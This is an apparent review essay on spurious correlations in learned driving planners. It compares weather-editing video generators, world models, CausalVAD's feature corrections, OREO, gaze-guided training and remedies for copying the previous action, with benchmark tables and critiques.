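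Control maps can omit details that matter for driving, such as which lights are on. The outline of a car is much the same whether its brake lights are on or off, and a line drawing of a traffic light need not show which lamp is lit. The model has to fill in those colours, and a wrong colour could remove the expert's reason for braking. Neither score in the table would necessarily reflect this error, since a car with the wrong lights is still recognisable as a car.

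Hu and colleagues don't discuss limitations, but their training data suggest another one. Many of their examples come from ACDC, a set of 4,006 photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They turned each photograph into a 45-frame video by zooming in steadily towards the vanishing point, as if the camera were driving forward. As a result, the snowflakes grow larger but never fall. nuScenes adds real footage of rain and night, but none of fog or snow.

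### Learning from real bad weather

RealWeather, from August 2026, makes the strongest case so far that generators can learn weather from real footage. Ning and colleagues started with videos of real rain, snow and fog and made artificial sunny versions of them. They adapted Cosmos-Predict2.5, an NVIDIA model that generates driving video, in four steps.

1. They made "pseudo-clear" videos. An image editor changed the first frame of each bad-weather video to clear weather, and another model carried that look through the rest of a two-second clip. Edges, depth and the outlines of lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians kept the scene in place. The researchers blanked out puddles and snow-covered areas in the edge and depth maps, because the model might otherwise have drawn them again.
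2. They trained the main model on 4,000 pairs. It received a pseudo-clear video and had to produce the real bad-weather video.
3. They taught it to remove weather. The researchers took 1,000 real clear videos, evened out the lighting to match the pseudo-clear style, and had the model add bad weather. They then trained it to turn the results back into the real clear videos.
4. They replaced the pseudo-clear inputs. The model removed the weather from real bad-weather videos, and the researchers used the results as inputs for 3,000 new pairs. These clear versions had more of the sun glare and motion blur found in real footage.

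In every pair, the video the model had to produce was real and only the input was artificial, so the model was never trained to imitate simulated rain. The pairs also avoid the main fault of CycleGAN, because both videos in a pair should show the same traffic, and painting in an extra car would increase the model's error.

Fog is a difficult case because the clear image in a pair can't show what the fog had hidden. Ning and colleagues told the image editor to leave background areas hidden by fog as plain sky. The pairs in step 2 therefore contain few examples of a distant building fading into fog, although this fading is fog's main effect.

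Training on pairs did not fully stop the model from distorting the scene, so Ning and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model generates several videos, and training favours those with higher rewards. To calculate the reward, a segmentation network outlines the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the input and output videos. The score for each kind of object is the area where the two outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover, and the reward is a weighted sum of the three scores.

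The researchers calculated this reward without changing the weather. They gave the model no written prompt, so it tended to reproduce the original weather, and then compared the outlines. Comparing outlines from a clear video and a foggy one would have been unreliable. In the fog of the earlier example, a car at 150 metres keeps only 5% of its contrast, so the segmentation network would probably miss it. The overlap would then be zero even if the fog were perfect, and training would push the model towards fog that leaves distant cars visible. To keep the model from forgetting how to change the weather, the researchers alternated this stage with more training on pairs.

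This solution depends on the model generalizing what it learned to videos in which the weather does change. The reward also covers only vehicle outlines, not whether brake lights are on. But RealWeather has an advantage over AutoAWG here because it takes the original colour video as input, so it doesn't have to infer which lights are lit.

For the tests, Ning and colleagues converted 100 clear videos to fog, rain and snow. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, rated their realism from 1 to 5 after seeing real examples. The researchers separately measured how much the conversion had changed the structure of each scene.

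| Method | Source of the weather | Realism | Structural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherEdit | Simulated particles and an edited background | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| IntrinsicWeather | Network trained on simulator images | 4.68 | 0.04 |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | Diffusion model with control maps | 4.16 | 0.02 |
| AutoAWG | Diffusion model with control maps | 4.82 | 0.03 |
| Wan2.1-VACE | General video editor | 2.24 | 0.01 |
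| RealWeather | Diffusion model trained on real bad weather | 4.99 | 0.04 |

RealWeather scored highest on realism, but three of its rivals changed the structure less. Ning and colleagues attribute some of this smaller change to cautious editing, which fits Wan2.1-VACE, since it hardly changed the weather. This explains AutoAWG less convincingly, because it came close to RealWeather on realism with slightly less structural change. RealWeather's advantage was clearer in removing bad weather from 200 videos, where it scored 4.51, compared with 4.29 for IntrinsicWeather and 1.51 for AutoAWG.

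Replacing the pseudo-clear inputs during training raised realism from 4.47 to 4.99. Without that step, the model sometimes treated sun glare as part of the weather and drew unnatural rain or snow around it. Reinforcement learning raised the average overlap of the outlines from 0.54 to 0.69. For thin objects, a score in this range can still mean a close match, because even a small shift lowers the overlap sharply. If a lane marking 10 pixels wide shifts sideways by 2 pixels, the overlap is 8 pixels out of a total of 12, or 0.67.

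Comparing RealWeather with AutoWeather4D shows that the field is moving fast but may be giving up precise control. In March 2026 Liu and colleagues described wheel spray as a remaining challenge, and five months later RealWeather was producing it, along with windscreen wipers clearing the rain. But an engineer using AutoWeather4D can raise the density of the fog by a chosen amount or switch on a single street lamp. RealWeather takes written descriptions of the type and strength of the weather, and Ning and colleagues acknowledge that users can't specify where snow should settle or puddles should form. Variety may matter more than exact control for breaking a spurious correlation, but control matters more for finding the fog density at which a driving model fails.

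RealWeather is also slow. It produces about 2.5 frames per second on eight NVIDIA B200 processors, so an hour of video from one camera at 25 frames per second would take about ten hours to convert. That is fast enough for preparing training data but not for live simulation. Ning and colleagues did not train a driving or perception model on the converted videos, so their results cover the quality of the simulated weather but not its effect on driving.

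### World models at Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA

Companies now use world models to generate driving video, in addition to editing recorded clips. The generated video responds to instructions, including the car's actions, so companies can change the weather in a scene that nobody has recorded.

Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, announced such a model in February. Its engineers adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. With a written instruction, they can make a scene cloudy, foggy, rainy, snowy or sunny, or set it at any of six times of day. One example shows a tropical street with palm trees covered in snow. Such a scene could help against spurious correlations because it shows snow without the northern streets where cameras usually record it. Waymo attributes this ability to the huge and varied collection of videos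 used to train Genie 3, which offers more to learn from than the company's own recordings alone.

General world models have continued to improve since then. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a version with more advanced physics, and Google DeepMind advertises that users can change the weather while the simulation runs.

Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, has offered control over the weather since its first world model in 2023. The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles* describes prompts as simple as "It is" followed by "rainy" or "snowy". According to *GAIA-2* (2025), the model's successor has separate settings for the weather, the time of day, the country, the road layout and the position of each vehicle. Engineers can therefore reduce confounding by varying the weather independently of the place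 and the traffic. This works only if changing one setting doesn't also change what the others control, and a model trained on British, American and German recordings could still associate rain with British streets.

NVIDIA publishes open models and recipes for this work, which other companies can download and adapt. NVIDIA's *How to Scale Data Generation for Physical AI* explains how to change the weather in driving videos with Cosmos Transfer. The recipe combines four control maps, weighted 0.5 for object types, 0.4 for depth, and 0.1 each for edges and a blurred copy of the original. The low weight on edges reflects the trade-off that Hu and colleagues measured. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* now directs developers to Cosmos 3, a newer family of models released in May 2026, and lists new weather and lighting among the models' uses for driving data.

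Cosmos Transfer can also repaint scenes from a game engine. In one of its recipes, NVIDIA starts with a CARLA scene, has a language model add words such as "snow falling" or "puddles" to a description of it, and uses the new description to generate the video. This combines CARLA's exact labels with a more realistic picture and adds snow, which CARLA 0.9 lacks. The towns and traffic still come from CARLA, however, so the method improves the scenes' appearance more than their variety.

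The companies have published much less evidence than the academic researchers. Waymo's announcement contains demonstrations but no test results. Wayve uses its latest model, GAIA-3, to test driving software. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that simulated tests closely match real driving and that the rate of rejected synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. EVMagz describes the match as a finding from early internal tests. Outsiders also lack a good way to check such results. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes all existing benchmarks as inadequate for deciding whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use.

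## The case for correcting the model's internal features

Even a generator that simulates rain perfectly changes only the weather. The same recordings may also link braking to junctions, certain vehicles or the lane layout, and a model can learn those links however much the weather is varied. Tang and colleagues therefore correct the model's features, the lists of numbers into which it converts the camera images. They argue that this covers the space of possible confounders more densely than image edits, which are limited by the quality of the simulator.

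The argument for correcting the model's internal features is strongest for false cues that nobody has thought of. Anything in the images that influences the planned path has to pass through those features, so a misleading cue must leave a trace there even if no engineer could name it. Removing that trace requires no simulated images, so it avoids the sim-to-real gap, and it doesn't reuse the original labels, which might be wrong in fog.

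Changing the weather would not break either of the two correlations that Tang and colleagues give as examples. Pedestrians and strollers often appear together in driving data, so a model may recognise a pedestrian partly by the stroller. And if other cars in the data brake mostly at intersections, the model may learn to slow down at intersections in general. It could then brake at an empty one, or react late when a car brakes somewhere else.

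### Subtracting the context

CausalVAD builds on VAD-tiny, a small version of the VAD planner. VAD represents a scene with "queries", each a list of numbers about one thing. An object query might describe a parked car, a map query a lane divider, and an agent query the likely movement of another road user. The planner combines the agent and map queries to plan a path.

The researchers first run a trained VAD model over the whole training set and store its queries. A clustering algorithm groups similar queries, and the average of each group becomes a prototype. There are 10 object prototypes, 3 map prototypes and 6 agent prototypes, matching the number of object categories in nuScenes, kinds of map line in nuScenes, and possible paths that VAD predicts for each road user. The prototypes form a "confounder dictionary", which stands in for the hidden context.

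Next, the researchers train a new network from scratch with two kinds of correction built in. The first adjusts the scores that the network uses to classify objects and map lines:

A = Softmax(QZᵀ / √D)

L_bias = AB

L_final = L_obs − λ ⊗ L_bias

Q contains the queries, Z the prototypes, and D is the number of values in each query. The first line compares every query with every prototype and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. In the second line, the learned matrix B converts the weights into an estimate of how much the context has raised or lowered each class score. The third line multiplies this estimate by a learned weight λ for each class and subtracts the result from the original scores L_obs.

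Suppose a query has a weight of 0.8 on a prototype typical of people beside strollers and, under B, this prototype adds 2 points to the "pedestrian" score. If the other prototypes add nothing, the estimated bias is 1.6 points. With a λ of 0.5, the correction lowers the score by 0.8 points.

The second correction changes the queries themselves before the network uses them to predict movements or plan a path:

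C_spur = Attention(S_in, Z, Z)

G = σ(MLP([S_in, C_spur]))

S_clean = S_in − G ⊗ C_spur

The attention step blends the prototypes according to their similarity to the incoming query S_in. The result, C_spur, is the part of the query that could have been predicted from the context. A small network (MLP) takes S_in and C_spur as inputs and outputs a gate G, with values between 0 and 1, that controls how much of C_spur to subtract. The gate is meant to keep the correction from removing useful information.

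This second correction uses map prototypes to clean the object and agent queries, and object and agent prototypes to clean the map queries. Tang and colleagues give the example of a bus that cuts in front of the car. Vehicles in straight lanes nearly always go straight in nuScenes, so the features of the bus resemble the straight-lane prototype. Subtracting the part they share makes the bus's sideways movement stand out, and the planner slows down.

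The corrections make the network only slightly larger and slower, adding 4.7 million parameters to a network of 119.3 million and raising the time per frame from 179 to 185 milliseconds. But they require retraining. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) starts from the same back-door path but avoids retraining by checking a finished planner.

### Better driving than VAD-tiny

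CausalVAD beat VAD-tiny in nearly all the driving tests Tang and colleagues report. The first eight rows of the table come from open-loop tests on nuScenes.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance error | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Collisions | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Distance error when going straight | 0.75 m | 0.55 m |
| Distance error when turning | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Distance error with the car's reported speed set to 0 | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
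| Distance error with the reported speed set to 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |
| Collisions with heavy noise in the agent queries | 1.87% | 0.38% |
| Collisions with heavy noise in the map queries | 2.37% | 0.49% |
| NAVSIM score | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Bench2Drive routes completed successfully | 14.18% | 19.42% |

The NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results are the most persuasive, because open-loop distance error is a poor predictor of closed-loop driving performance. The researchers trained both models only on nuScenes, so the gain carried over to benchmarks the models had not been trained on. CausalVAD is still far from the best model at closed-loop driving. DriveMoE, which its developers optimised for closed-loop driving, scored 74.22 on Bench2Drive and completed 48.64% of the routes.

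The corrections also helped a different planner, SparseDrive, though by less. Its distance error fell from 0.58 to 0.53 metres and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.06%.

Tang and colleagues describe 0.54 metres as the lowest error among the methods they compared, but in their own table they list ORION, which plans with the help of a vision-language model, at 0.34 metres. A low error also doesn't require causal corrections. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues built a deliberately simple planner that learned only from recorded paths and received no information about the car's speed. Its error on nuScenes was 0.55 metres, although they used their own scoring code.

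About three quarters of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, so a model may learn to go straight by default. In the turning test, CausalVAD's error was 36% lower than VAD-tiny's in turns and 27% lower on straight stretches, which is some evidence that CausalVAD relies less on this default.

Li and colleagues' speed test is harder to interpret. Setting the reported speed to zero multiplied VAD-tiny's error by 9.4 and CausalVAD's by 8.9, so the two models depended on speed to a similar degree. In closed-loop driving, the same change lowered VAD-tiny's Bench2Drive score by 30.6 points and CausalVAD's by 31.8. CausalVAD had a clear advantage only in open-loop driving when the reported speed was set to an impossible 100 metres per second, which increased its error 11-fold and VAD-tiny's 25-fold.

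VAD-tiny reacts to speed even though Tang and colleagues say their baseline has no inputs for the car's own state. The information probably enters earlier, when VAD converts camera images into a top-down view. Li and colleagues point out that this step uses the car's motion, which earlier work had overlooked.

The noise tests can't show whether CausalVAD cut spurious links or weakened real ones. Tang and colleagues added random noise to the agent or map queries and took the model's stability as proof that it had cut the spurious links. But agent queries also describe the cars that a planner should react to. A planner that used them properly should get worse when noise hides them, and one that ignored other cars would look very robust. CausalVAD's low collision rate without noise suggests that it doesn't ignore other cars, but it may still respond to them less than it should.

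### What the dictionary can cover

The experiments include no comparison between CausalVAD and a model trained on simulated weather, and no separate results for rain, fog or darkness. The claim that feature corrections cover more of the confounder space than weather changes is therefore supported only by argument.

Tang and colleagues cite *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) for image changes, but it does not fill this gap. ChauffeurNet is a planner that takes a drawn, top-down map as input, and its training changes the car's path but never the weather. Tang and colleagues' criticism of simulators doesn't depend on this citation, because the trade-off that Hu and colleagues measured between visible weather and recognisable traffic does limit realism. However, that limit doesn't show that clustering can address more spurious correlations than simulation can.

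A dictionary built from one dataset can hold only contexts that occur in that dataset. nuScenes has no fog or snow, so no prototype can represent the effect of either. Attention can blend prototypes into far more than 19 contexts, but blending dry and rainy scenes does not produce snowy ones. A weather generator can add snow to images of a city even if no camera has recorded snow there.

CausalVAD's dictionary may not even include rain. It has 10 object prototypes, but would need 20 to store a wet and a dry version of each of the 10 object categories. The clustering is more likely to separate cars from pedestrians than wet cars from dry ones, because the original network learned its queries in order to tell objects apart.

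Enlarging the dictionary from 19 prototypes to 35 did not help. The distance error rose from 0.54 to 0.56 metres and the collision rate from 0.11% to 0.13%. With only 10 prototypes, the error was 0.58 metres and the collision rate 0.15%. Tang and colleagues conclude that too many prototypes are redundant. They may be right, since dividing the same recordings more finely adds no new contexts, but differences this small could also be due to chance. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea of dense coverage.

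The prototypes may also contain information that should influence the driving. CausalVAD creates them by clustering the queries for cars, pedestrians and lanes, which include the reasons for braking as well as the context. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar dictionary, with 128 or 256 prototypes depending on the dataset, to stop a network from judging people's emotions by their surroundings. Its method blanks out the person in each photo before clustering so that the prototypes represent only the background.

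The best defence of CausalVAD is that it mostly subtracts one kind of information from another. For example, map prototypes can remove from a bus's features only what resembles a road layout. But road layout is sometimes a good reason to expect a movement, as when a lane ends and the cars in it will merge. The model relies on its learned gate to keep such information.

### The same expression for two different things

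Tang and colleagues justify the subtraction with a short derivation. They assume that a feature is the sum of a causal part, which depends on the scene S, and a spurious part, which depends on the context z. They also assume that averaging the scores over contexts gives nearly the same prediction as averaging the probabilities. From this they obtain their equation S.3:

P(Y | do(S)) ≈ Softmax(φ_causal(S) + E_z[φ_spur(z)])

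Here φ_causal is the causal part, φ_spur is the spurious part, and E_z is an average over contexts. Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The derivation then says that an ordinary model, trained on biased data, produces

φ_obs ≈ φ_causal(S) + E_z[φ_spur(z)]

and that subtracting the last term recovers the causal part. This is equation S.4:

φ_causal(S) ≈ φ_obs − E_z[φ_spur(z)]

The ordinary model's output φ_obs is the expression inside the brackets of S.3. Taken literally, the derivation implies that the biased model already makes the correct causal prediction and that the subtraction moves the output away from that prediction.

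The mistake in CausalVAD's derivation seems to be notational and can be repaired. The derivation writes two different averages as E_z. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the source of the averaging step, distinguishes them. Ordinary training weights each context z by P(z | S), how often it occurs with the scene S, while an intervention weights it by P(z), how often it occurs overall.

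The distinction matters for the two recording campaigns from the first section because most of the wet frames came from the city, where experts braked more often regardless of the road surface. The table gives braking rates in per cent.

| Calculation | Wet road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rate in the recordings | 34 | 16 |
| Minus the average over all contexts (25) | 9 | −9 |
| Minus the average over contexts for that road surface (34 or 16) | 0 | 0 |
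| Plus the average over all contexts (25) | 25 | 25 |

Subtracting the overall average leaves the 18-point gap between wet and dry roads unchanged. Subtracting the average for each surface removes the gap, and adding back the overall average gives 25%, the same result as backdoor adjustment. CausalVAD's calculation resembles the subtraction in the third row, because its attention weights depend on the query. CausalVAD never adds back the overall average, but that average is the same for every scene, so later layers could learn it as a constant. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues instead have the network add a context term to its scores.

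The repaired version still depends on knowing how much of each feature comes from the context. In the example, the campaign label supplies this. CausalVAD has no such label, so it has to estimate the context from the same queries it is meant to correct.

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows why inferring the hidden context from the scene is a problem. If a method could do this perfectly, each scene would belong to exactly one context, and no recording would show how the expert acts in the same scene in a different context, which backdoor adjustment requires. D'Amour proves that, without restrictions on how the inputs and the context produce the outcome, the data cannot determine the causal effect unless there was no confounding.

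Tang and colleagues' assumption that the causal and spurious parts add up could count as a restriction, but it isn't enough by itself. In one of D'Amour's examples, all the effects are linear and additive, yet the same data fit both a causal effect of the opposite sign and one almost twice as large as the true effect.

Researchers who defend such methods accept that the methods need strong assumptions. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019) advises against using one such method, the deconfounder, when the causes affect one another, as in a time series. The causes in driving data do affect one another, because the road layout affects how cars move and each moment affects the next. D'Amour suggests measuring a few extra variables that carry information about the hidden confounder. For driving, these might be the place and time of each recording.

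Tang and colleagues call their method, CausalVAD, a practical approximation of backdoor adjustment and say that it does not prove that the causal effect can be identified. That is reasonable for an engineering method, but it means the case for CausalVAD depends on its test results rather than on causal theory.

### What the training rewards

Adding a correction to the network does not change its training objective. CausalVAD trains on the same recordings as VAD, with the same loss function, so any cue that helps it match the expert still lowers its loss. In the earlier example with rain and a doubtful view of the car ahead, braking whenever it rained was the best possible strategy on the original frames, and it would remain so for a network with a built-in correction.

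Such a network could also learn to switch the correction off. Tang and colleagues freeze the prototypes because training might otherwise shrink them to zero and make the subtraction meaningless. But training also sets λ, the matrix B and the gate, and shrinking any of these would have much the same effect. Weather editing doesn't have this weakness, because it changes the data so that braking for rain is no longer a good strategy.

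One argument for CausalVAD is that real networks rarely find the best possible strategy, and their design affects which one they find. Subtracting what is typical of a straight lane could make a slight sideways movement easier to detect, so the network would need the false cue less. The improvement on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive fits this account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the additional layers improve the network's perception generally. CausalVAD's object detection accuracy rose from 27.37 to 30.46, and its road mapping accuracy from 48.62 to 50.97.

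Replacing the prototypes with random numbers would help to separate these explanations. If the gains remained, the additional layers would explain them. Tang and colleagues don't report this test, but *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (2023), an earlier paper on the emotion method, does. EmotiCon, a network for recognising emotions, scored 35.28 without the dictionary, 39.13 with it and 35.12 with a random one, so using random numbers removed the whole gain. This is the best evidence that the prototypes themselves can improve results, though it comes from photos of people and from a dictionary that left the subject out.

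### Hiding whole objects

An older method, OREO, hides random objects from the network during training so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. It does not try to identify which features are spurious. Park, Seo and colleagues introduced OREO in 2021 in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*.

An experiment with the video game Pong showed the need for correcting a model's internal features. A network trained on the normal screen, including the scoreboard, earned an average of 3.1 points, but its average fell to −15.6 when the scoreboard was covered. A network trained with the scoreboard covered earned 16.6 points, and 15.9 when the scoreboard was visible again. The first network had learned to choose its actions partly from the score.

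OREO starts by training an autoencoder that divides each image into a grid and assigns one of 512 codes to every cell. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same or similar codes. For each training image, the method then switches off each code with a probability of 50% and minimises

−log π(a | f(s) ⊙ M)

In this formula, π is the probability that the network gives to the expert's action a, f(s) is the grid of features for the image s, and M is a mask that is zero in every cell whose code is off. OREO hides every cell with the same code at once, whereas ordinary dropout hides features one at a time, which lets the network recover a hidden part of an object from neighbouring features.

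Park and colleagues tested the method on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, the same false cue that de Haan and colleagues had used. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance.

| Method | What it changes in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behavioural cloning | Nothing | 73.2 |
| Cutout | Hides a random square of the image | 69.5 |
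| RandomShift | Shifts the image slightly | 88.1 |
| Dropout | Hides random single features | 79.0 |
| DropBlock | Hides random blocks of features | 91.7 |
| OREO | Hides all features with the same code | 105.6 |

This is a rare direct comparison between changing the image and changing the features, and the feature method performed better. However, neither image change was designed to alter the printed action, whereas a weather editor changes a cue that an engineer has chosen. A few games also account for much of OREO's lead, since its median score was only 51.2, against 49.8 for DropBlock and 44.1 for plain training.

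In the CARLA simulator, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with other traffic. Park and colleagues trained the models on 150 daytime demonstrations, so the results don't show whether OREO prevents a model from relying on the weather. Rain and dim light affect the whole image, so OREO might not work well against these effects, which remain visible everywhere else when it hides one kind of object.

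OREO also hides true cues, such as the car ahead, as often as false ones, such as a billboard beside the road. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it does not identify causal relationships.

### Following the driver's eyes

Recording where the expert looks is one way to tell true cues from false ones. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian usually looks at the pedestrian, not the dashboard light. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to record the gaze of people playing Atari games and driving in CARLA.

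For each frame, the method builds a mask that is bright where the person was looking. It also includes fainter spots for where they looked just before and just after, because people remember what they have seen and often look at things that are about to matter. The network then trains on two goals at once:

L = L_BC + λ L_GP

L_BC is the usual penalty for differing from the expert's action. L_GP is the average squared difference between the gaze mask and a map of where the network's features are most active. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The car doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

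On 15 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, GABRIL scored 27.1% higher on average than plain behavioural cloning. OREO scored 11.3% higher, and the two combined scored 29.3% higher. On the unaltered games, GABRIL and OREO each gained 13.0%, and the combination gained 21.9%. Gaze therefore helped more when the screen showed an obvious false cue.

The researchers used 200 demonstrations of ten driving tasks in CARLA, totalling 71 minutes of driving. GABRIL improved on behavioural cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new routes with different combinations of weather and lighting. The gain held up when the weather changed, which has not been shown for CausalVAD or OREO. However, the gain was modest, the sample was 40 routes, and the weather was simulated. The researchers left OREO out of this comparison because it trained too slowly.

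Gaze has an advantage over clustering because it adds information that the images and actions don't contain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a model is unaffected by false cues if the expert's gaze doesn't depend on those cues and the gaze map contains everything the model uses to choose its action. They concede that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a gaze map doesn't show whether a traffic light is red or green.

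The first condition is especially doubtful for weather, because a driver in fog may look at the nearest lane marking instead of the distant traffic. Eye tracking is also harder in a real car than at a desk, although in two of the games the method worked reasonably well with gaze data for only 20% of the recordings.

Gaze shows the network where to look within a frame, so it can't help when the false cue is the expert's previous action, which the network can infer by comparing consecutive frames. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not design GABRIL for that problem and leave it to future work.

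## The case that the car's own motion is the worse shortcut

Changing the weather does not stop a model from copying the expert's previous action. If engineers change a whole clip to rain, every car in it moves as before, so a model can still tell from the clip how fast the recording car was going and whether it was braking. Some researchers see the car's own motion as the most damaging false cue in driving data. Weather changes also do not alter two other suspected false cues, the points that mark the car's route and road users who have no bearing on what the car should do.

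### Copying the last action

Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows a car waiting at a red light for 20 seconds and then driving for 10. A model that always repeats the expert's previous action is wrong in only one of the 300 frames, when the driver sets off. When the model drives, however, the previous action is its own, so once it has braked it keeps braking, even after the light turns green. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, where they use a similar example.

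The earlier example of a doubtful view of the car ahead helps explain why training favours copying the previous action. The camera cue was right 75% of the time, so it multiplied or divided the odds of braking by 3. Suppose the expert repeats the previous action in 99% of frames. After a frame with braking, the odds of braking again are 99 to 1, and a "no car" cue lowers them only to 33 to 1. If the camera's errors are independent of the previous action, the cue would have to be right more than 99% of the time to outweigh that action. Editing the weather changes neither how often the cue is right nor how often the expert repeats an action.

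A model can infer the previous action from consecutive frames, so leaving that action out of the inputs does not remove the shortcut. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have used the terms "copycat problem", "inertia problem" and "causal confusion" for the same failure.

The second name comes from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a network in the CARLA simulator on single camera images and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so the network linked low speed with not accelerating and had trouble restarting after a stop. The share of test drives that failed this way grew as the researchers added training data.

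To reduce the problem, they had the network predict the car's speed from the image as a second task. This encourages it to notice visible reasons for a speed, such as a clear road or a red light, instead of relying on the speed input. The table gives the percentage of test drives completed:

| Traffic | Familiar town and weather, without speed prediction | Familiar, with | New town and weather, without | New, with |
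|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

Codevilla and colleagues emphasise that traffic lowered success more than new surroundings did. For the network with speed prediction, dense traffic lowered the success rate by 55 points in familiar conditions, while a new town and new weather lowered it by only 7 points on empty roads. In regular traffic, though, the new surroundings lowered it by 27 points.

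On empty roads in the new town and weather, performance fell by 26 points without speed prediction and by 7 with it. Much of what looked like sensitivity to unfamiliar surroundings disappeared when speed prediction reduced the network's need for the speed input. Because the town and the weather changed together, these figures don't show how much of the loss was due to weather.

Wen and colleagues tried a more direct remedy on six simulated robots. One network converts the last two observations into features e_t, and a second network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action a_{t−1} from those features and the current action a_t. The first network learns to prevent this by maximising

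H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t)

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the features and the current action are known. The adversary receives the current action so that the first network gains nothing by hiding information that both actions share. Otherwise it might also discard what it needs in order to act.

With an added penalty on the amount of information in the features, the method raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296 for a walking robot and from 293 to 1,086 for a hopping one. For the hopping robot, the version without this penalty had ten times the prediction error of ordinary imitation on held-out demonstrations but earned more than twice the reward. The ordinary model's low error came largely from copying. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that gains on camera images were not yet significant, so the method is unproven for driving.

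Another remedy is to let the model practise with its own history. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, describes driving models that begin a turn and then keep turning in circles because they copy their own early mistakes. An expert's recordings don't contain those mistakes, but a model that drives during training can learn from them as it learns to match the expert's whole drives. This requires a simulator or a safe place to make mistakes.

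### Changing the car's path

ChauffeurNet, the Waymo planner that Tang and colleagues cite as an example of image changes, was an early attempt to deal with copying in a real car. It plans from a top-down drawing that a separate perception system makes from camera and laser data. The drawing contains lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route and boxes for other road users, but no weather to edit.

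The drawing also includes a trail of dots marking the car's positions over the past eight seconds. Bansal and colleagues realised that a network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail showed the car already slowing down. They therefore erased all of the trail except the current position in half of the training examples.

They also created situations that careful drivers rarely get into. Partway along a recorded path, they moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to the original destination. Unlike a weather edit, this changes the label along with the input.

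Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or leave the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths and added penalties for predicted car positions that overlap other objects or the area off the road. The recordings contain no collisions, so without the altered paths the collision penalty would have had little effect after the first stage of training. To keep the network from imitating the bad paths, they switched off the imitation part of the training for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and some supporting tasks.

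They compared five versions of the planner in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a bad position on a bend |
|---|---|---|
| M0: imitation with half of the trails erased | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| M1: M0 plus altered paths | Hits it about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds |
| M2: M1 plus penalties | Hits it about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds |
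| M3: M2 with half the weight on imitation | Hits it about half the time | Always recovers |
| M4: M2 with imitation switched off at random | Hits it 10% of the time | Always recovers |

M4 still did worse than M3 behind a slow car, where it sometimes tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road. On recorded drives, M4 also predicted the human's path less accurately than M0, even though M0 drove much worse.

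All five versions had half of their trails erased, so comparing them doesn't show how much the erasing helped. The case for erasing them is based more on a sensible argument about stop signs than on a measurement.

Bansal and colleagues tested directly whether M4 responded to the right causes. They ran 20 scenes with and without a stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles, keeping everything else the same. M4 behaved correctly every time. They then used it to drive a real car, which handled stop signs and turns.

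### Planning with blank camera images

The most direct comparison between weather and motion comes from nuScenes, the dataset Tang and colleagues used to train CausalVAD. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network on the car's past path, speed and similar data, without camera or lidar input. The network planned about as well as systems that used cameras, and its average distance error was about 20% lower.

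Li and colleagues objected that the human driver's past path could reveal part of the answer, so they removed it. With only speed, acceleration, turning rate and a driving command, the network still had an error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, which used six cameras as well as the car's speed.

They then altered VAD's inputs one at a time. The last two columns show how accurately VAD detected objects and mapped the road.

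| Change | Distance error | Collisions | Object detection | Road mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Artificial snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 36.1 | 29.4 |
| Artificial fog | 0.45 m | 0.30% | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Artificial rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 29.1 | 13.0 |
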